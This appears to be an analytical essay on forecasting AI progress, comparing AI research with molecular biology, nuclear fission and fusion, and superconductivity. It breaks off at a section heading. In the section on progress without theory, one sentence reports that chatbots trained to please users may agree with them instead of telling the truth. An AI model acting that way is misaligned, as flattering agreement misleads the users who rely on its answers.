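More computing power led to discoveries in AI only when researchers had methods that improved with scale, so it is an imperfect analogue of the telescope in astronomy. Computers improved throughout the AI winters, but the rule-based programs of the time gained little from them. Even in the 2010s, other machine learning methods could not exploit graphics chips and large datasets as well as neural networks could.

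A better candidate is the trainable neural network, together with the software and chips needed to run it. Networks have a lineage of the kind Collins described. Researchers enlarged LeNet's design to make AlexNet, learned to train networks by having them predict the next word in a text, and in 2017 introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. They now often modify a network that someone else has already trained. More computing power makes larger networks possible, much as bigger batteries let Davy separate substances that smaller ones could not.

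Networks also produce new phenomena. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers create the objects they study, and that each generation of systems has new abilities and new ways of failing. Unlike astronomers, who discover planets that were already there, AI researchers train a model and then have to find out what it can do.

AI researchers also have the kind of agreement Collins described, since they agree much more about what works than about why. When Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received a prize at a leading AI conference in 2017, they compared deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) to alchemy. Yann LeCun, who had designed LeNet, replied that avoiding effective methods because no one yet has a theory of them is like looking for lost keys only under the street light. They did not resolve the argument, and researchers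 went on building larger networks.

If this account is right, a forecaster should ask whether AI researchers can keep getting better equipment, and who has access to it. Koch and Peterson cite an estimate that training the largest version of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 from scratch cost $1 million to $2 million, which they consider far more than academics can afford. Slower growth in computing power could therefore slow discovery even while the number of AI researchers was rising.

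### Sharing data, code and scores

Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes AI's rapid progress to the way its researchers share their work. Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, argues that three practices came together in the 2010s:

- **Shared data.** Anyone can download the data behind a result.
- **Shared code.** Anyone can rerun the whole analysis exactly, including the steps that a written paper would leave out.
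- **Scored challenges.** Competitors work on the same public data, a fixed measure scores their entries, and a public leaderboard ranks them.

Donoho calls the combination frictionless reproducibility. A researcher who hears of a new result can rerun it within minutes, change something and see whether the score improves. If it does, the researcher posts the new version and others start from there. In earlier decades, reproducing a colleague's computation could mean working out undocumented steps and might still fail, so experienced researchers tended to distrust results from elsewhere.

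He argues that all three practices are necessary by considering cases that have only two. The Netflix Prize offered $1 million for better movie recommendations, provided data and scored entries, but competitors did not have to share their code, so others could not easily build on it. In some clinical research, teams share algorithms and scores but must keep patients' data private. Researchers who share data and code without a challenge have no agreed task, so they cannot easily show that one result improves on another.

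Most of the evidence is Donoho's own experience and a set of examples. While working with a computational biologist, he watched a software package called Seurat go from unfamiliar to required within a few meetings. He thinks it spread mainly because it was easy to use and made attractive plots, "almost divorced from other considerations." This shows that a method can spread quickly when it is easy to adopt, but not that the field was discovering more.

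Differences in how fields share data and code may help explain why some progress faster than others. Psychologists and cognitive scientists rarely store data in a standard form, and their shared code often contains errors. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large replication analysis in which 38 percent of the code was unusable and only 31 percent of the workflows were reproduced. But machine learning's faster progress could also have other explanations, such as enormous investment and experiments that run entirely on computers.

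#### The argument against an AI singularity

Donoho was writing after the release of ChatGPT, when many people were discussing a possible AI "singularity," a point beyond which AI would transform or even end human affairs. He borrows a test from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which a singularity arrives when the time between notable events falls to zero. Donoho argues that the time needed to reproduce a computational result has fallen almost to zero, and that the time a field needs to adopt a new method is falling with it. He concludes that a singularity is under way, and that it is a change in how research is done. In his view, outsiders see a stream of improvements and wrongly infer that a few companies possess some mysterious power.

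He also claims that deep learning was replaceable. If another method had won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and received the same money and attention, researchers would have improved that one in a similar way.

Even if Donoho's explanation of past progress is right, we can infer little from it about how far progress will go. Researchers who can improve almost anything they can score might also score AI systems on their ability to do AI research. His explanation would then be a reason to expect these systems to get better at AI research, as many believers in a singularity do.

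Two of his forecasts are easier to check. He called the advantage that large companies get from scale "likely temporary," because an open community would keep narrowing the gap. He also expected scaling to produce less progress over the next decade than it had over the last, since training costs could not grow another hundredfold or thousandfold and larger models were bringing smaller and smaller gains in accuracy.

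#### The replies, and a test from biology

The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the article with 16 replies. Andrew Gelman, who wrote one of them, lists them all in his blog post *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024). Several respondents question how widely the idea applies. Juliana Freire asks whether it can scale beyond machine learning, and Keyon Vafa asks whether it is compatible with causal inference, the study of cause and effect.

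In *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, Gelman (2024) agrees that sharing helps but warns that a reproducible result can still be bad science. Colleagues in computer science had told him that much prominent work at top conferences could not be reproduced. He blames incentives, because a laboratory whose students must each present several breakthroughs a year will be tempted to tune a method to one problem and leave out the details. Gelman also objects to Donoho's suggestion that research without all three practices is not truly empirical, since that would exclude nearly all science until recently.

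In a blog post, Jessica Hullman describes a graph of certified robustness, a measure of how well image-recognition systems resist deliberate attempts to fool them. Scores had barely improved in seven or eight years, although researchers had standard datasets and regularly published new methods. Having a shared score evidently doesn't guarantee that a field will improve it quickly.

Protein structure prediction, one of Donoho's own examples, is a harder test for his account. Every two years since 1994, biologists have held a contest called CASP, in which teams predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Donoho says that the contest followed all three practices "rigorously" and that predictions gradually improved. Then Google DeepMind entered with AlphaFold, a deep-learning system, and on its second attempt largely solved the task. If the three practices were enough for rapid progress,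 it is unclear why the field needed about 25 years and an outside company. Collins's account fits the timing better, because the jump came when a new research technology arrived. Still, DeepMind could hardly have trained AlphaFold without the protein structures that biologists had shared, and without their contest, it would have struggled to show so convincingly that the system worked.

### A score in place of peer judgment

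Koch and Peterson also discuss scored challenges, but they emphasize who imposed them. They distinguish two ways of deciding what counts as progress. In most basic science, researchers judge one another's results over several years on many qualities, such as novelty, simplicity and explanatory power. Alternatively, someone can choose a task and a measure, and researchers can judge results by the score. This is faster and leaves less to argue about, but whoever chooses the task gains control over what the field works on.

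In its early decades, AI had little evaluation of either kind. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, followed the motto "Fund people, not projects!" and gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963. A small group of leading researchers helped the agency plan its programs. According to a history commissioned by DARPA, its managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and judged presentations partly by how confident the speakers seemed. The boom in "expert systems," programs that applied hand-written rules, had collapsed by the end of that decade.

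In 1985 Allen Sears, a program manager at DARPA, proposed a contest for speech recognition. Each team's program would transcribe recordings it had not been given before. The team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. DARPA held the first contest in 1987, and a statistical program from BBN Technologies narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. More teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won decisively.

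Researchers had known about this statistical method since the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering." Koch and Peterson think linguists dismissed it largely because computers were too slow, and data too scarce, for it to work well. So faster computers and more data gave the method its advantage, and the contest made that advantage hard to ignore.

#### Evidence that the field narrowed

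Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including officials who had introduced the contests, researchers from several eras of AI, and critics of deep learning. Interviews help reconstruct what funders intended, but officials may overestimate the importance of their own programs.

The two researchers also analyzed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 in 14 leading venues. They searched for terms associated with five approaches to AI and estimated how quickly new papers on each appeared. Papers on deep learning surged in 2013, while output on the other approaches stayed roughly level and so shrank as a share of the growing field.

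This is good evidence that the field narrowed, but not that benchmarks sped up discovery, because the analysis counts papers and the data begin six years after the first contest. The case for faster progress therefore depends on the interviews and on individual successes, such as speech recognition.

The timing also suggests that benchmarks alone did not narrow the field. Several approaches coexisted for 25 years after the first contest. Journals and theorists still valued methods that were simple or needed little data, and no approach was far ahead on accuracy. Then graphics chips and large datasets gave neural networks a lead, and technology companies had the money to extend it.

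On this account, researchers will keep enlarging the current kind of model as long as that raises scores. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees some improvement, whereas conceptual breakthroughs are unpredictable. Relying on larger models should therefore make progress easier to forecast in the short run. It also leaves researchers with fewer alternatives if enlarging models stops raising scores.

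#### Where scores work less well

In 2017 social scientists organized the Fragile Families challenge, a prediction contest using data on American families. They wanted to see whether competition could bring progress in a field where explanations had produced little agreement. Koch and Peterson report that the machine-learning models of the time could not overcome the sparse data. Scoring predictions is of limited use when the available data and methods cannot support better ones. This fits Collins's view that social scientists first need new research technology.

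AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but Koch and Peterson say that scientists are no closer to understanding how proteins fold. Whether AlphaFold counts as rapid discovery depends on whether the forecast is about useful predictions or explanations.

In machine learning, benchmark scores have been more informative than critics expected. Moritz Hardt's essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) explains that a model's exact accuracy on one dataset often fails to carry over to another, but the ranking of models usually does. Researchers built a dataset, ImageNot, to differ as much as possible from ImageNet except in size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the ranking stayed the same.

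Hardt warns that this stability has weakened for language models. They train on much of the internet, so a high score can reflect better preparation for a particular test. Many benchmarks now combine many tasks, and adding weak models to the comparison can change how the best ones rank. As models become more capable than the people who evaluate them, researchers are also running out of ways to test them. If benchmark scores have driven AI's progress, less reliable scores might eventually slow it.

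### The test from closed laboratories

The leading AI companies have abandoned much of the sharing that Donoho considers essential. After GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code for its main models. In 2025 DeepMind introduced stricter internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026). The Information (2026) also reports that leading AI companies are publishing less of their research.

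Counts of academic papers may exaggerate the change. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, notes in an article reposted by Roughly Daily that many companies now announce their work in blog posts and technical reports. He thinks what matters is whether they release enough code, data or model weights (the numbers that determine a model's responses) for others to check and extend the work. That is close to Donoho's standard, which the leading American laboratories increasingly fail to meet for their most capable models.

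AI systems completed increasingly long software tasks even as the leading companies became much more secretive. This counts against the strong claim that a field must share its work publicly to keep advancing quickly, but it does not refute Donoho's account of the 2010s, when most of the important work was public.

Sharing may have moved inside AI companies. A large laboratory can give all its researchers the same data, code and tests, and they can rerun a colleague's experiment as easily as Donoho's open community could. Outsiders have little direct evidence of how well this works. If it works well, his mechanism still operates, but within each company rather than across the field, and rival companies waste effort rediscovering one another's results.

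People also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Fortune, citing the data firm Zeki, reports that of those who left DeepMind over a recent twelve-month period, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers suggest that the stricter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists. If so, rules meant to keep knowledge inside the company may have encouraged some of the people who had it to leave. The only evidence for this is that the stricter rules and the departures came at about the same time.

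Alternatively, secrecy may have slowed progress, but rapid growth in computing hid the effect. No one can observe how fast AI would have advanced if the companies had stayed open. Counting exchanges within one company as "sharing" would rescue Donoho's theory too easily, because almost any well-run laboratory would then qualify, and forecasters could no longer use the theory to predict whether secrecy will slow a field.

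Donoho's forecast that the companies' lead would disappear has done poorly so far. In 2024, Koch and Peterson predicted roughly the opposite, that open models would always lag behind as long as scale mattered. At the end of 2026, the strongest models are still closed and the best open ones are some months behind. Three years of open research have not closed the gap, though it could still disappear, since Donoho gave no date.

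The forecast about scaling extends a few more years. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Koch and Peterson interviewed, said that the cost of training runs had already risen from $1 million to $100 million. Another hundredfold increase would bring it to $10 billion. Donoho thought such an increase impossible, but it looks affordable given what large technology companies already spend on AI infrastructure. He may still be right that each increase in spending produces a smaller gain in accuracy. But a small gain in average accuracy can make a large practical difference, for example if it lets a model finish a long task without a fatal mistake.

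Koch and Peterson's account fits the closed laboratories best because it depends more on measurable targets than on openness. Companies can pursue a score in secret. The account also explains why they would, since a better score helps attract customers and investors even if no one else can reproduce it.

### Progress without theory

None of the three explanations requires researchers to understand why their methods work. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, examines how AI could advance so far without that understanding, and argues that modern AI research has pursued reliable performance at the expense of clear concepts and scientific understanding. AI developers often use testing in place of a theory of how their systems should behave, whereas aeronautical engineers have a well-understood theory to test an aircraft against.

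Trial and error works unusually well in AI because developers can use the same measure of performance to judge a system and to improve it. They train a model to raise a score, check the result and train again. Medical researchers cannot do this with patients, for practical and ethical reasons. AI developers can also estimate a larger model's error before paying to train it. They do this by extrapolating from "scaling laws," observed regularities in how a model's error falls as they add data and computing, though they cannot fully explain the pattern.

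People could trace every step of a rule-based program in symbolic AI, but these programs failed outside narrow settings. So understanding how a system works was not enough for progress in early AI, and later AI progressed without it. Fields in which theory came first are a poor basis for predicting that AI will stall until someone explains intelligence.

Nguyen also describes cases where the score improves without a matching improvement in what people wanted. Image classifiers can learn to recognize cows partly by the grass behind them, and then do worse when the cow is on a beach. Chatbots trained to please users may agree with them instead of telling the truth. A small change in a benchmark's tasks can alter which method appears best.

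One philosophical analysis suggests that AI's weakness at learning continually over long periods may persist partly because there are no strong benchmarks for it. More generally, progress should be fastest where people can check success easily, as in mathematics, and slower where they can't agree on a measure. The analysis doesn't test this statistically, but forecasters can use it to choose analogies. A field that had reliable, rapid tests of success is a better guide to AI's progress in programming than to its progress in giving wise political advice.

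### How AI compares with two other fields

The table applies these conditions to AI, protein structure prediction and psychology. A judgment is marked "firm" if the documented history largely settles it, and "tentative" if it depends on interpretation or limited evidence.

| Condition | AI in 2026 | Protein structure prediction | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment that keeps producing new phenomena | Yes: neural networks and the chips that run them (tentative) | Yes, since deep learning arrived (tentative) | Mostly lacking, if Collins is right about the social sciences (tentative) |
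| Shared data | Common in academic work, limited at leading companies (firm) | Yes (firm) | Partial, and rarely in a standard form (firm) |
| Code that others can rerun | Common in academic work, rare for leading models (firm) | Yes, according to Donoho (tentative) | Often not (firm) |
| Scored challenges | Yes, since 1987 (firm) | Yes, since 1994 (firm) | Uncommon (tentative) |
| Targets set by outside funders or companies | Largely (firm) | No, scientists organized their own contest (firm) | Mostly not (tentative) |
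| Rapid progress on stated tasks | Yes (firm) | Gradual at first, then a sudden jump (firm) | Little sign of it (tentative) |
| Agreement among researchers | On which methods work, but not on why (firm) | On AlphaFold's success, but not on how proteins fold (tentative) | Limited (tentative) |

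## Molecular biology, nuclear energy and superconductivity as comparisons

Good equipment, shared data and scored challenges are features of a field at one point in time. A forecaster drawing an analogy with another field also needs its history, which shows what followed from such conditions and how long it took. Molecular biology, nuclear energy and superconductivity have well-dated histories that differ greatly. For each, it helps to ask what drove the field, what an observer at the time would have predicted, what happened, and whether the same causes are at work in AI.

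### Molecular biology

No well-known forecast of AI progress is based on molecular biology, so the field serves only as a test case. *Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact* (2026), an essay from the newsletter FreakTakes, comes closest to a published comparison, but it uses the field's early history to advise wealthy AI donors on funding science, not to predict what AI will be able to do.

Warren Weaver, a mathematician, took over the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932. From 1933 he paid researchers to apply the tools of physics and chemistry to biology, which then relied mainly on the optical microscope. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he called the program "vital essences," then "experimental biology," and from 1938 "molecular biology." For about two decades the field received roughly 80 percent of his division's budget. The Rockefeller Foundation says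 the goal was a field that could sustain itself. The program closed in 1951, after 18 years, around the time that government and industry began to fund such research on a larger scale. Its length happens to match the median time to establishment in Snodin and Kinniment's study.

An observer in 1938 would have had little reason to predict a revolution. According to the FreakTakes essay, many of the program's key experiments in its first five years failed or barely worked. The Archive Center describes progress at "a lightning pace," but it keeps the foundation's own records, and its account may be too favorable. In 1948 the physicist Leo Szilard still wondered whether such a young field was too risky to join. Five years later James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA.

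Weaver's admirers point out that 15 of the 18 Nobel Prizes for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965 went to people the foundation had supported. On average, it had begun funding them more than 19 years earlier, according to *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation*. These figures don't show how many grantees achieved little, or how many of the winners would have succeeded with other money. The historian Pnina Abir-Am argues that the foundation sped up the use of molecular methods in the life sciences but did not directly bring about molecular biology. García Deister (2011), in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología molecular revisada*, extends that criticism to the operon model, an account of how bacteria switch genes on and off. The foundation also helped pay for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI, a field that then went through two booms and slumps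 before its rapid advance in the 2010s. The workshop grant was tiny compared with the foundation's funding for molecular biology, so this isn't a fair test of Weaver's methods, but it shows that a good funder's support does not guarantee steady progress.

The field's later growth depended more on its tools. In 1973 researchers joined DNA from two species, and by 1977 they could copy genes in bacteria and read their sequences quickly. In the 1980s the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) let them copy a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times in a few hours. These were research technologies of the kind Collins described.

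#### The bandwagon in cancer research

*The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), by the sociologist Joan Fujimura, describes how these tools spread to laboratories that had not invented them. Fujimura interviewed scientists, administrators and company managers, and observed work in university and industrial laboratories. She uses "bandwagon" to mean many people and organizations committing their resources to one approach.

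Cancer researchers adopted a package that combined a theory with standard techniques for testing it. The theory was that normal genes in every cell can turn into cancer-causing genes, called oncogenes. It helped researchers choose which gene to study and interpret the result, while the techniques made the experiment feasible for people without special skill. One researcher told Fujimura that the logical steps were to identify a protein, copy its gene and then sequence the gene.

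The techniques had become much easier to use. In the 1970s a student with no sequencing experience took seven months to read about 1,000 letters of DNA, and his supervisor cited this in a Nobel lecture as evidence that the method was easy. By 1982 laboratories could buy a manual of recipes, and by 1986 machines routinely did work that had once been enough for a thesis. Suppliers sold the necessary enzymes by mail. One laboratory received so many requests for its oncogene probes (pieces of DNA used to find a particular gene) that a technician spent all day preparing them, until the laboratory handed the job to a nonprofit collection.

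Fujimura concludes that by 1984 researchers were joining the oncogene bandwagon mainly because so many others had already joined. The National Cancer Institute moved money to oncogenes partly because its virus program, which had cost almost $1 billion, was under attack and the new theory made that spending look worthwhile. The institute's director also found oncogenes easier to explain to Congress than molecular genetics. Students followed the grants. One who had been studying immunology recalled his professor telling him, "There's the funding, go for it."

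The National Institutes of Health, the cancer institute's parent agency, spent $16.3 million on genetic manipulation in cancer research in 1977 and $194.4 million in 1987, doubling about every 2.8 years before adjusting for inflation. Spending on oncogene projects rose even faster, from $5.5 million in 1983, when the agency created that category, to $103.2 million in 1987, though some of the rise may be older work under a new label. The cancer institute's total budget barely changed between 1984 and 1987, so much of the growth came from money moved from other approaches. Chemotherapy research had lost about 30 percent of its funding in six years.

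All this happened before anyone knew whether the theory would help patients. In 1984 *Science* still described the evidence that oncogenes cause human cancers as circumstantial. A senior scientist complained to Fujimura that young researchers avoided fundamental problems because they needed quick results to win grants. Rapid growth showed that the package was cheap, productive and good for careers, so the number of papers was weaker evidence about cancer than it seemed.

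AI has had a comparable package since the 2010s. Its theory is that larger neural networks trained on more data perform better, and its methods include free software, rented chips and networks that others have already trained. A student can modify an existing model for little money, so Fujimura's account helps explain why so many people have entered the field. It applies less to the largest models, which few laboratories can afford to train. Fujimura studied only one bandwagon, which was successful, and she leaves open whether such packages matter as much elsewhere.

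#### Knowledge grew faster than medicine

*Newsweek* wrote in 1984 that oncogene discoveries would "surely lead to better forms of diagnosis and treatment." They did, but slowly. Researchers identified the first oncogene in human tumors, a member of the *ras* family, in 1982, and the first drug to act directly on a mutant *ras* protein reached American patients in 2021. Some other targets were easier. Regulators approved imatinib, which blocks the product of a different oncogene, in 2001, and it made one form of leukemia manageable for most patients.

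An essay from Markov Bio, written around 2022, argues that this gap is general. Sequencing a human genome cost between $5,000 and $50,000 in 2010–2011 and was approaching $100 by 2022. The largest studies of individual cells had grown from tens of thousands of cells to millions. The essay contends that medical progress did not speed up to match. Its author wants biologists to replace their present methods with machine learning, and so has a reason to stress those methods' failure, but the long wait for a *ras* drug fits the argument.

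RNA vaccines show one cause of the delay. According to Snodin and Kinniment's *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, the field began in the early 1990s with success in delivering RNA, probably helped by PCR. Then the injections turned out to have deadly side effects in animals, most funders lost interest, and two scientists spent about a decade solving the problem. Laboratory tools can speed up experiments on cells without making it easier to get a treatment safely into a body. Clinical trials add several years because researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients.

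A forecaster in 1984 would have been right to expect more oncogene papers and more knowledge of genes, but mostly wrong to expect cures within a decade. AI development is more like laboratory biology than medicine, because developers can test most changes to a model in hours or days. Medicine is a better guide to uses of AI that depend on slow real-world trials.

### Nuclear fission

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine." Leo Szilard, the physicist who later hesitated over molecular biology, read a report of the speech in *The Times* the next day. While walking through London, he thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron could make a nucleus release energy and two more neutrons, those could do the same to two other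 nuclei, and the process would sustain itself.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell retells this story in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and in many talks. He says nuclear energy went from impossible to essentially solved in less than a day. He argues that AGI could likewise be a few ideas away, and that experts' confidence that it is distant is not a good reason for society to postpone work on its risks. He doesn't use the story to predict a date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, makes a similar point with a later episode. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10 percent, and he achieved one in 1942.

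Both examples support Russell's modest conclusion that confident experts can be wrong about what is possible even when the answer is close. But "essentially solved" is too strong, because Szilard did not know which element would release the extra neutrons, and those he tried did not work. It took until December 1938 for the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann to find evidence that uranium nuclei split, and they were investigating something else. Rutherford was also right about the method he knew. Nearly all the charged particles that physicists fired at nuclei missed, so the process used far more energy than it released.

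Nobody in 1933 could have put a sensible date on nuclear power, because its arrival depended on a property of uranium that no one had discovered. By the spring of 1939 the position was very different. Several teams had measured how many neutrons each fission releases and found that it was more than one, so a chain reaction was possible in principle. What remained was to lose fewer of them. Let *k* be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After *n* generations the number of fissions is

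N(n) = N(0) · kⁿ

After a thousand generations, the reaction rate falls to about 0.004 percent of its original value if *k* is 0.99, but rises to about 21,000 times that value if *k* is 1.01. A small increase in *k* near 1 can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows.

Fermi's group built a series of trial piles of uranium and graphite. In 1941 they obtained a *k* of about 0.87, and with purer materials and a better arrangement they reached 1.0006 in Chicago on December 2, 1942. Someone tracking *k* would have seen steady progress toward a known threshold, whereas someone tracking useful power would have seen none for years and then a sudden breakthrough. Because the work was secret, only insiders could track *k*.

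The war explains the rest. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, most of it on plants to produce bomb material, because its leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first. AI has comparable funding and rivalry between states. AI researchers also know, as the physicists did, that their goal is physically possible. Physicists knew from precise measurements that nuclei contain enormous energy, and the human brain shows that matter can produce general intelligence.

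AI researchers have no equivalent of *k* for AGI. Yudkowsky has compared self-improving AI to Fermi's pile, which would make *k* the number of further improvements each improvement leads to. This is a useful way to state the question, but no one has measured that number as physicists measured neutrons, and it might change as the easy improvements run out.

### Why fusion did not follow

Nuclear energy also includes one of the clearest failures of forecasting by analogy, the expectation that fusion would become a power source as quickly as fission had. Fission went from discovery to a reactor in four years, and twelve years later, in 1954, a Soviet plant used it to supply electricity to a grid. Fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, seemed likely to progress similarly, since American scientists had already used it in a bomb in 1952.

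In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. He predicted that within two decades scientists would find a way to control the release of fusion energy. He conceded that the technical problems were formidable, but pointed out that fewer than fifteen years had passed since Fermi's first nuclear reactor. He was using the speed of progress in fission as a reason for optimism about controlled fusion.

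Governments seem to have reasoned in much the same way. Snodin and Kinniment think fusion research grew because people expected fusion to develop as quickly as fission had in the 1940s and to be as strategically important. A false report of controlled fusion in 1951 persuaded several countries that a race had begun. When controlled fusion proved very hard for everyone and lost its military importance, these countries declassified their work, and an international research field formed almost at once. Snodin and Kinniment are not fusion specialists and call their summaries speculative, but Bhabha's speech is independent evidence that the comparison with fission influenced expectations.

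The two decades in his forecast ended in 1975 without success. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California became the first laboratory to get more energy from a controlled fusion reaction than it delivered to the fuel. Its lasers put in about 2 megajoules and the fuel released about 3, but the lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules of electricity.

Fission and fusion start and spread differently. A neutron has no electric charge, so it can enter a uranium nucleus at room temperature, and the fission releases more neutrons that can split other nuclei. Fusion requires nuclei to collide at very high speeds, because they are all positively charged and repel one another. In a reactor, this means heating the fuel to more than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and it loses its heat quickly unless something confines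 it. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion heats and compresses the fuel, which burns before it can fly apart, but a power station can't use that method.

In late 1955 the British engineer John Lawson calculated what a reactor would need. A modern version of his condition for the easiest fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, is

n · T · τ ≥ about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

Here *n* is the density of the plasma, *T* is its temperature in energy units, and τ is the time it would take to lose its heat. With 10²⁰ particles per cubic meter at 170 million degrees (about 15 keV), the plasma has to hold its heat for two seconds. Experimental machines of the 1950s lost their heat in a tiny fraction of that time because of instabilities that physicists had not foreseen.

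Fusion and fission had many similarities, including many of the same scientists, laboratories and backers, and both release energy stored in nuclei. But fission had advanced quickly because neutral particles carried the reaction from one nucleus to the next, and fusion lacked that mechanism. Hesse's second requirement rules out such an analogy, because fusion was known to lack something essential to the causal connection. Bhabha's audience could have seen this at the time, because physicists had understood electrical repulsion between nuclei for decades, but they needed Lawson's calculation, or one like it, to see how much the difference mattered.

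Fusion physicists nevertheless made rapid progress. Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, they raised the product of density, temperature and confinement time roughly 10,000-fold, but they had started so far below the threshold that this was not enough. AI systems have improved just as dramatically on many scales, but on most of them nobody knows what value would correspond to AGI.

### Superconductivity

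A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, but only below a critical temperature. Researchers measure this temperature in kelvins (K), which count up from absolute zero. Room temperature is a little under 300 K. The record for the highest critical temperature is simple to define and has more than a century of data, which makes it convenient for studying sudden progress.

The research group AI Impacts has used it for that purpose. Its *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) is part of its work on whether AI might advance in a sudden jump. The study adds one case to a larger count and does not claim that AI will follow superconductivity in particular, so the full comparison is again a test case.

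| Year | Material | Record at ordinary pressure | Record under high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4 K | |
| 1973 | Niobium and germanium | 23 K | |
| 1986 | First copper oxide | about 35 K | |
| 1987 | Yttrium barium copper oxide (YBCO) | 93 K | |
| 1993 | Copper oxide containing mercury | 133 K | 164 K |
| 2015 | Hydrogen and sulfur | | 203 K |
| 2019 | Lanthanum and hydrogen | | 250 K |
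| 2025 | Lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen | | 298 K |
| 2026 | Copper oxide containing mercury, after treatment | 151 K | |

The record temperature for superconductivity rose slowly for 75 years. According to AI Impacts, theory at the time apparently put the upper limit at 30 K. Both the trend and the theory would therefore have led a forecaster in 1985 to predict a rise of a few more degrees at most. Then Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, found superconductivity in a copper oxide, a kind of ceramic that few people had considered. Within a year Paul Chu and colleagues had reached 93 K. AI Impacts calculates that these two steps equalled 26 and 140 years of progress at the previous rate.

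Physicists rushed into the field, and in March 1987 nearly 2,000 of them crowded into a New York hotel for a session of 51 short talks that lasted until after three in the morning. Newspapers called it the "Woodstock of physics." The field was cheap to enter because a laboratory could make YBCO by grinding and baking ordinary powders, and could test it in liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K and costs far less than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors required. The low cost of entry was also a feature of Fujimura's bandwagon, but unlike the cancer researchers, the newcomers had no agreed theory to help them choose what to try next.

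AI Impacts' data end in 1993, by which time the rate of progress had risen from 0.41 to 5.7 K a year. Extending the faster rate from the 133 K record would have put a room-temperature superconductor at ordinary pressure in about 2022. Instead, the record stood for more than thirty years. Research continued, but *Investigation on Record Ambient-Pressure Superconductivity via Pressure Quenching* notes that significant advances after 1993 came only under high pressure.

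Chu's group at the University of Houston broke the record in March 2026. They squeezed a mercury-based copper oxide to raise its critical temperature, then released the pressure in a way that kept part of the increase. National Academies slides on the method call it a "non-chemical route" because it changes the state of a known compound without changing its formula. The result was 151 K, an average gain of about 0.55 K a year since 1993, close to the rate before the copper oxides. The new state is fragile. Dumé (2026), in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*, reports that it lasts at least about three days at 77 K. The record is still about 140 degrees short of room temperature, as one of the researchers points out in SciTechDaily's *Scientists smash superconductivity record at normal pressure*.

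#### A slowdown on one scale only

If records set under high pressure count, the highest critical temperature rose from 164 K in 1993 to 298 K in 2025, about 4 K a year, although most of the increase came after 2014. In *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) compressed a speck of metal and a source of hydrogen between diamonds to about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. Resistance fell to zero, and a magnetic field lowered the critical temperature, as expected in a superconductor. The samples were too small to test whether they expelled magnetic fields, another standard sign. Journals have retracted a different group's earlier claims of near-room-temperature superconductivity, so replication by other labs matters, but this team reports thirteen reproducible runs.

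Unlike the rush of 1987, these advances came from a new research technology, which arrived long after that rush had ended. Song and colleagues explain that progress on hydrogen compounds was slow for decades, until researchers learned to predict crystal structures by computer. The team made its compound because a calculation had suggested it would work.

None of this has yet produced a practical material. Hanyu Liu, who co-wrote the paper, said in an interview for *How Close Are We to Superconductors That Are Actually Practical?* (Lee, 2026) that he does not expect a room-temperature superconductor for consumer electronics in the next 10 to 15 years. The materials scientist Zi-Kui Liu, also interviewed, lists what such a material would need besides a high critical temperature, including mechanical strength, a large current capacity and an affordable manufacturing process.

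AI forecasters face a similar choice of scale. A score that a model achieves with an enormous amount of computing resembles a superconductivity record set under enormous pressure. It shows what is possible, but most users care about what they can get at an ordinary price. The analogy is limited because the price of a given AI ability has usually fallen fast, while nobody found a comparable way to reduce the pressure.

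AI also resembles superconductivity in that a surprising result, in 2012, drew many people into a field without a good theory. But AI developers have been able to improve performance by spending more on chips and data, whereas superconductivity researchers could not raise the critical temperature by spending more. Rapid progress in AI has also lasted about twice as long as it did in superconductivity, where it lasted seven years, from 1986 to 1993.

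### What could have told the patterns apart

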